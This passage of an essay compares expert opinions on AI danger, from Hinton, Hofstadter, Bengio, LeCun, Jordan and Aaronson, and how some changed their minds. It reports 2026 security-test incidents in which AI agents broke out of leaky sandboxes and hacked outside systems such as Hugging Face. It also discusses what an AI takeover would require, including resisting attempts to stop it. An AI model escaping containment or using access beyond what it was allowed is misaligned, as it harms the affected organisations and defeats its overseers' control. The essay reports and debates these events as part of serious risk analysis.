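| **Takes machine intelligence or rapid progress seriously** | Turing, Good, Wiener, Russell, Yudkowsky | McCarthy, Narayanan and Kapoor |

The people in the first column fear different things. Bender and Gebru are mainly concerned with harm that people do with AI now, while Yudkowsky fears that AI will kill everyone. Ng and Etzioni, for their part, took the loss of jobs seriously. All four combinations have had able defenders, so a researcher's view of AI's intelligence is not enough to predict their view of its dangers.

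### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer and fall of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan likewise blamed bad engineering, and said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

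This account may well be correct. It also closely resembles Wiener's account of the broom, which did exactly what the apprentice had asked. If an agent can do harm by following its instructions in a badly built sandbox, the harm doesn't require malice, consciousness or a grasp of meaning. Searle's man in the Chinese Room could do similar harm without understanding the symbols he handles, if his rule book were good enough.

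LeCun's reason for calm had also changed. In 2024 he said that nobody had a design for a machine smarter than a cat. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he still said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and mostly reproduces existing knowledge, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, "Yann LeCun: 'AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction'"). Breaking into computers is a kind of software work, so the exception covers the incidents. His remaining arguments are that good safety standards can prevent such accidents and that AI improves too gradually for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly, and neither depends on AI being a trick.

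The incidents don't show that AI could take over the world. That would require a much wider range of abilities, including the ability to keep going while people tried to stop it, so the claim about scope is still relevant to the most extreme fears. To cause a smaller disaster, a system only needs to be good at one dangerous thing and have access to the internet.

### Changes of mind

Some well-known researchers have moved from the upper right of the table to the lower left. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that GPT-4 could supply far more facts than any person, although the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He thought its learning method might therefore be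 better than the brain's. Another reason was that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned, which people can't do.

Jordan dismisses this argument as science fiction with no credible steps. He describes Hinton as believing that we have figured out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon, but in 2023 Hinton's worry was that digital networks learn differently from brains, and perhaps better. Sharing what copies learn is also an ordinary part of training large models, in which many copies process different data and combine their adjustments. The weak part of the argument is the comparison of sizes. GPT-4 had read far more than any person could, so storing more facts per connection doesn't show that its method of learning is better.

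Hofstadter changed his mind in the same year. In 2022 he had written in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless about its own cluelessness. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He had believed that thought requires loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and he couldn't understand how a language model did so well when it computes each word in a single pass from input to output. Though he feared where the technology was going, he could still find its writing hollow. Within weeks he published a scathing article about a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

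Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio is now worried too, and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) reports his warnings. Of the three, only LeCun is not deeply concerned. All three know the methods about equally well, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of how neural networks work.

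*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), published on September 15, a week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, gives the most explicit account of a change of mind. Aaronson recalls that 20 years earlier, he and other computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of some hacker's basement without warning. If AI was ever going to take over, they said, there would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson says even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed.

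By September 2026 both signs had appeared. Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which people accept that AI can now do these things, deny that they ever doubted it, and say they will take notice only when it does the next thing. He describes his own view as the skeptical position of 2006, updated for events since then. He also writes that Yudkowsky was right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

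Aaronson is relying on memory, and he doesn't quote anyone who set these conditions in 2006. Even if these signs would appear before an AI takeover, it doesn't follow that AI will take over once they appear. But people who considered the signs very unlikely, and expected them mainly in a world where AI was becoming dangerous, should now be more worried than they were. They can revise their view of what the signs mean, as Hofstadter did with chess, if they can explain what they had misunderstood. The agents' leaky sandbox is such an explanation for the break-ins, but not for the mathematics.

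Aaronson thinks one would have to be "a particular kind of idiot" to deny what is happening. Within a month, two other experts, LeCun and Jordan, had called the fears science fiction. So far, this fits Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that experts would still disagree about whether the danger was real, even when there were many signs of it.
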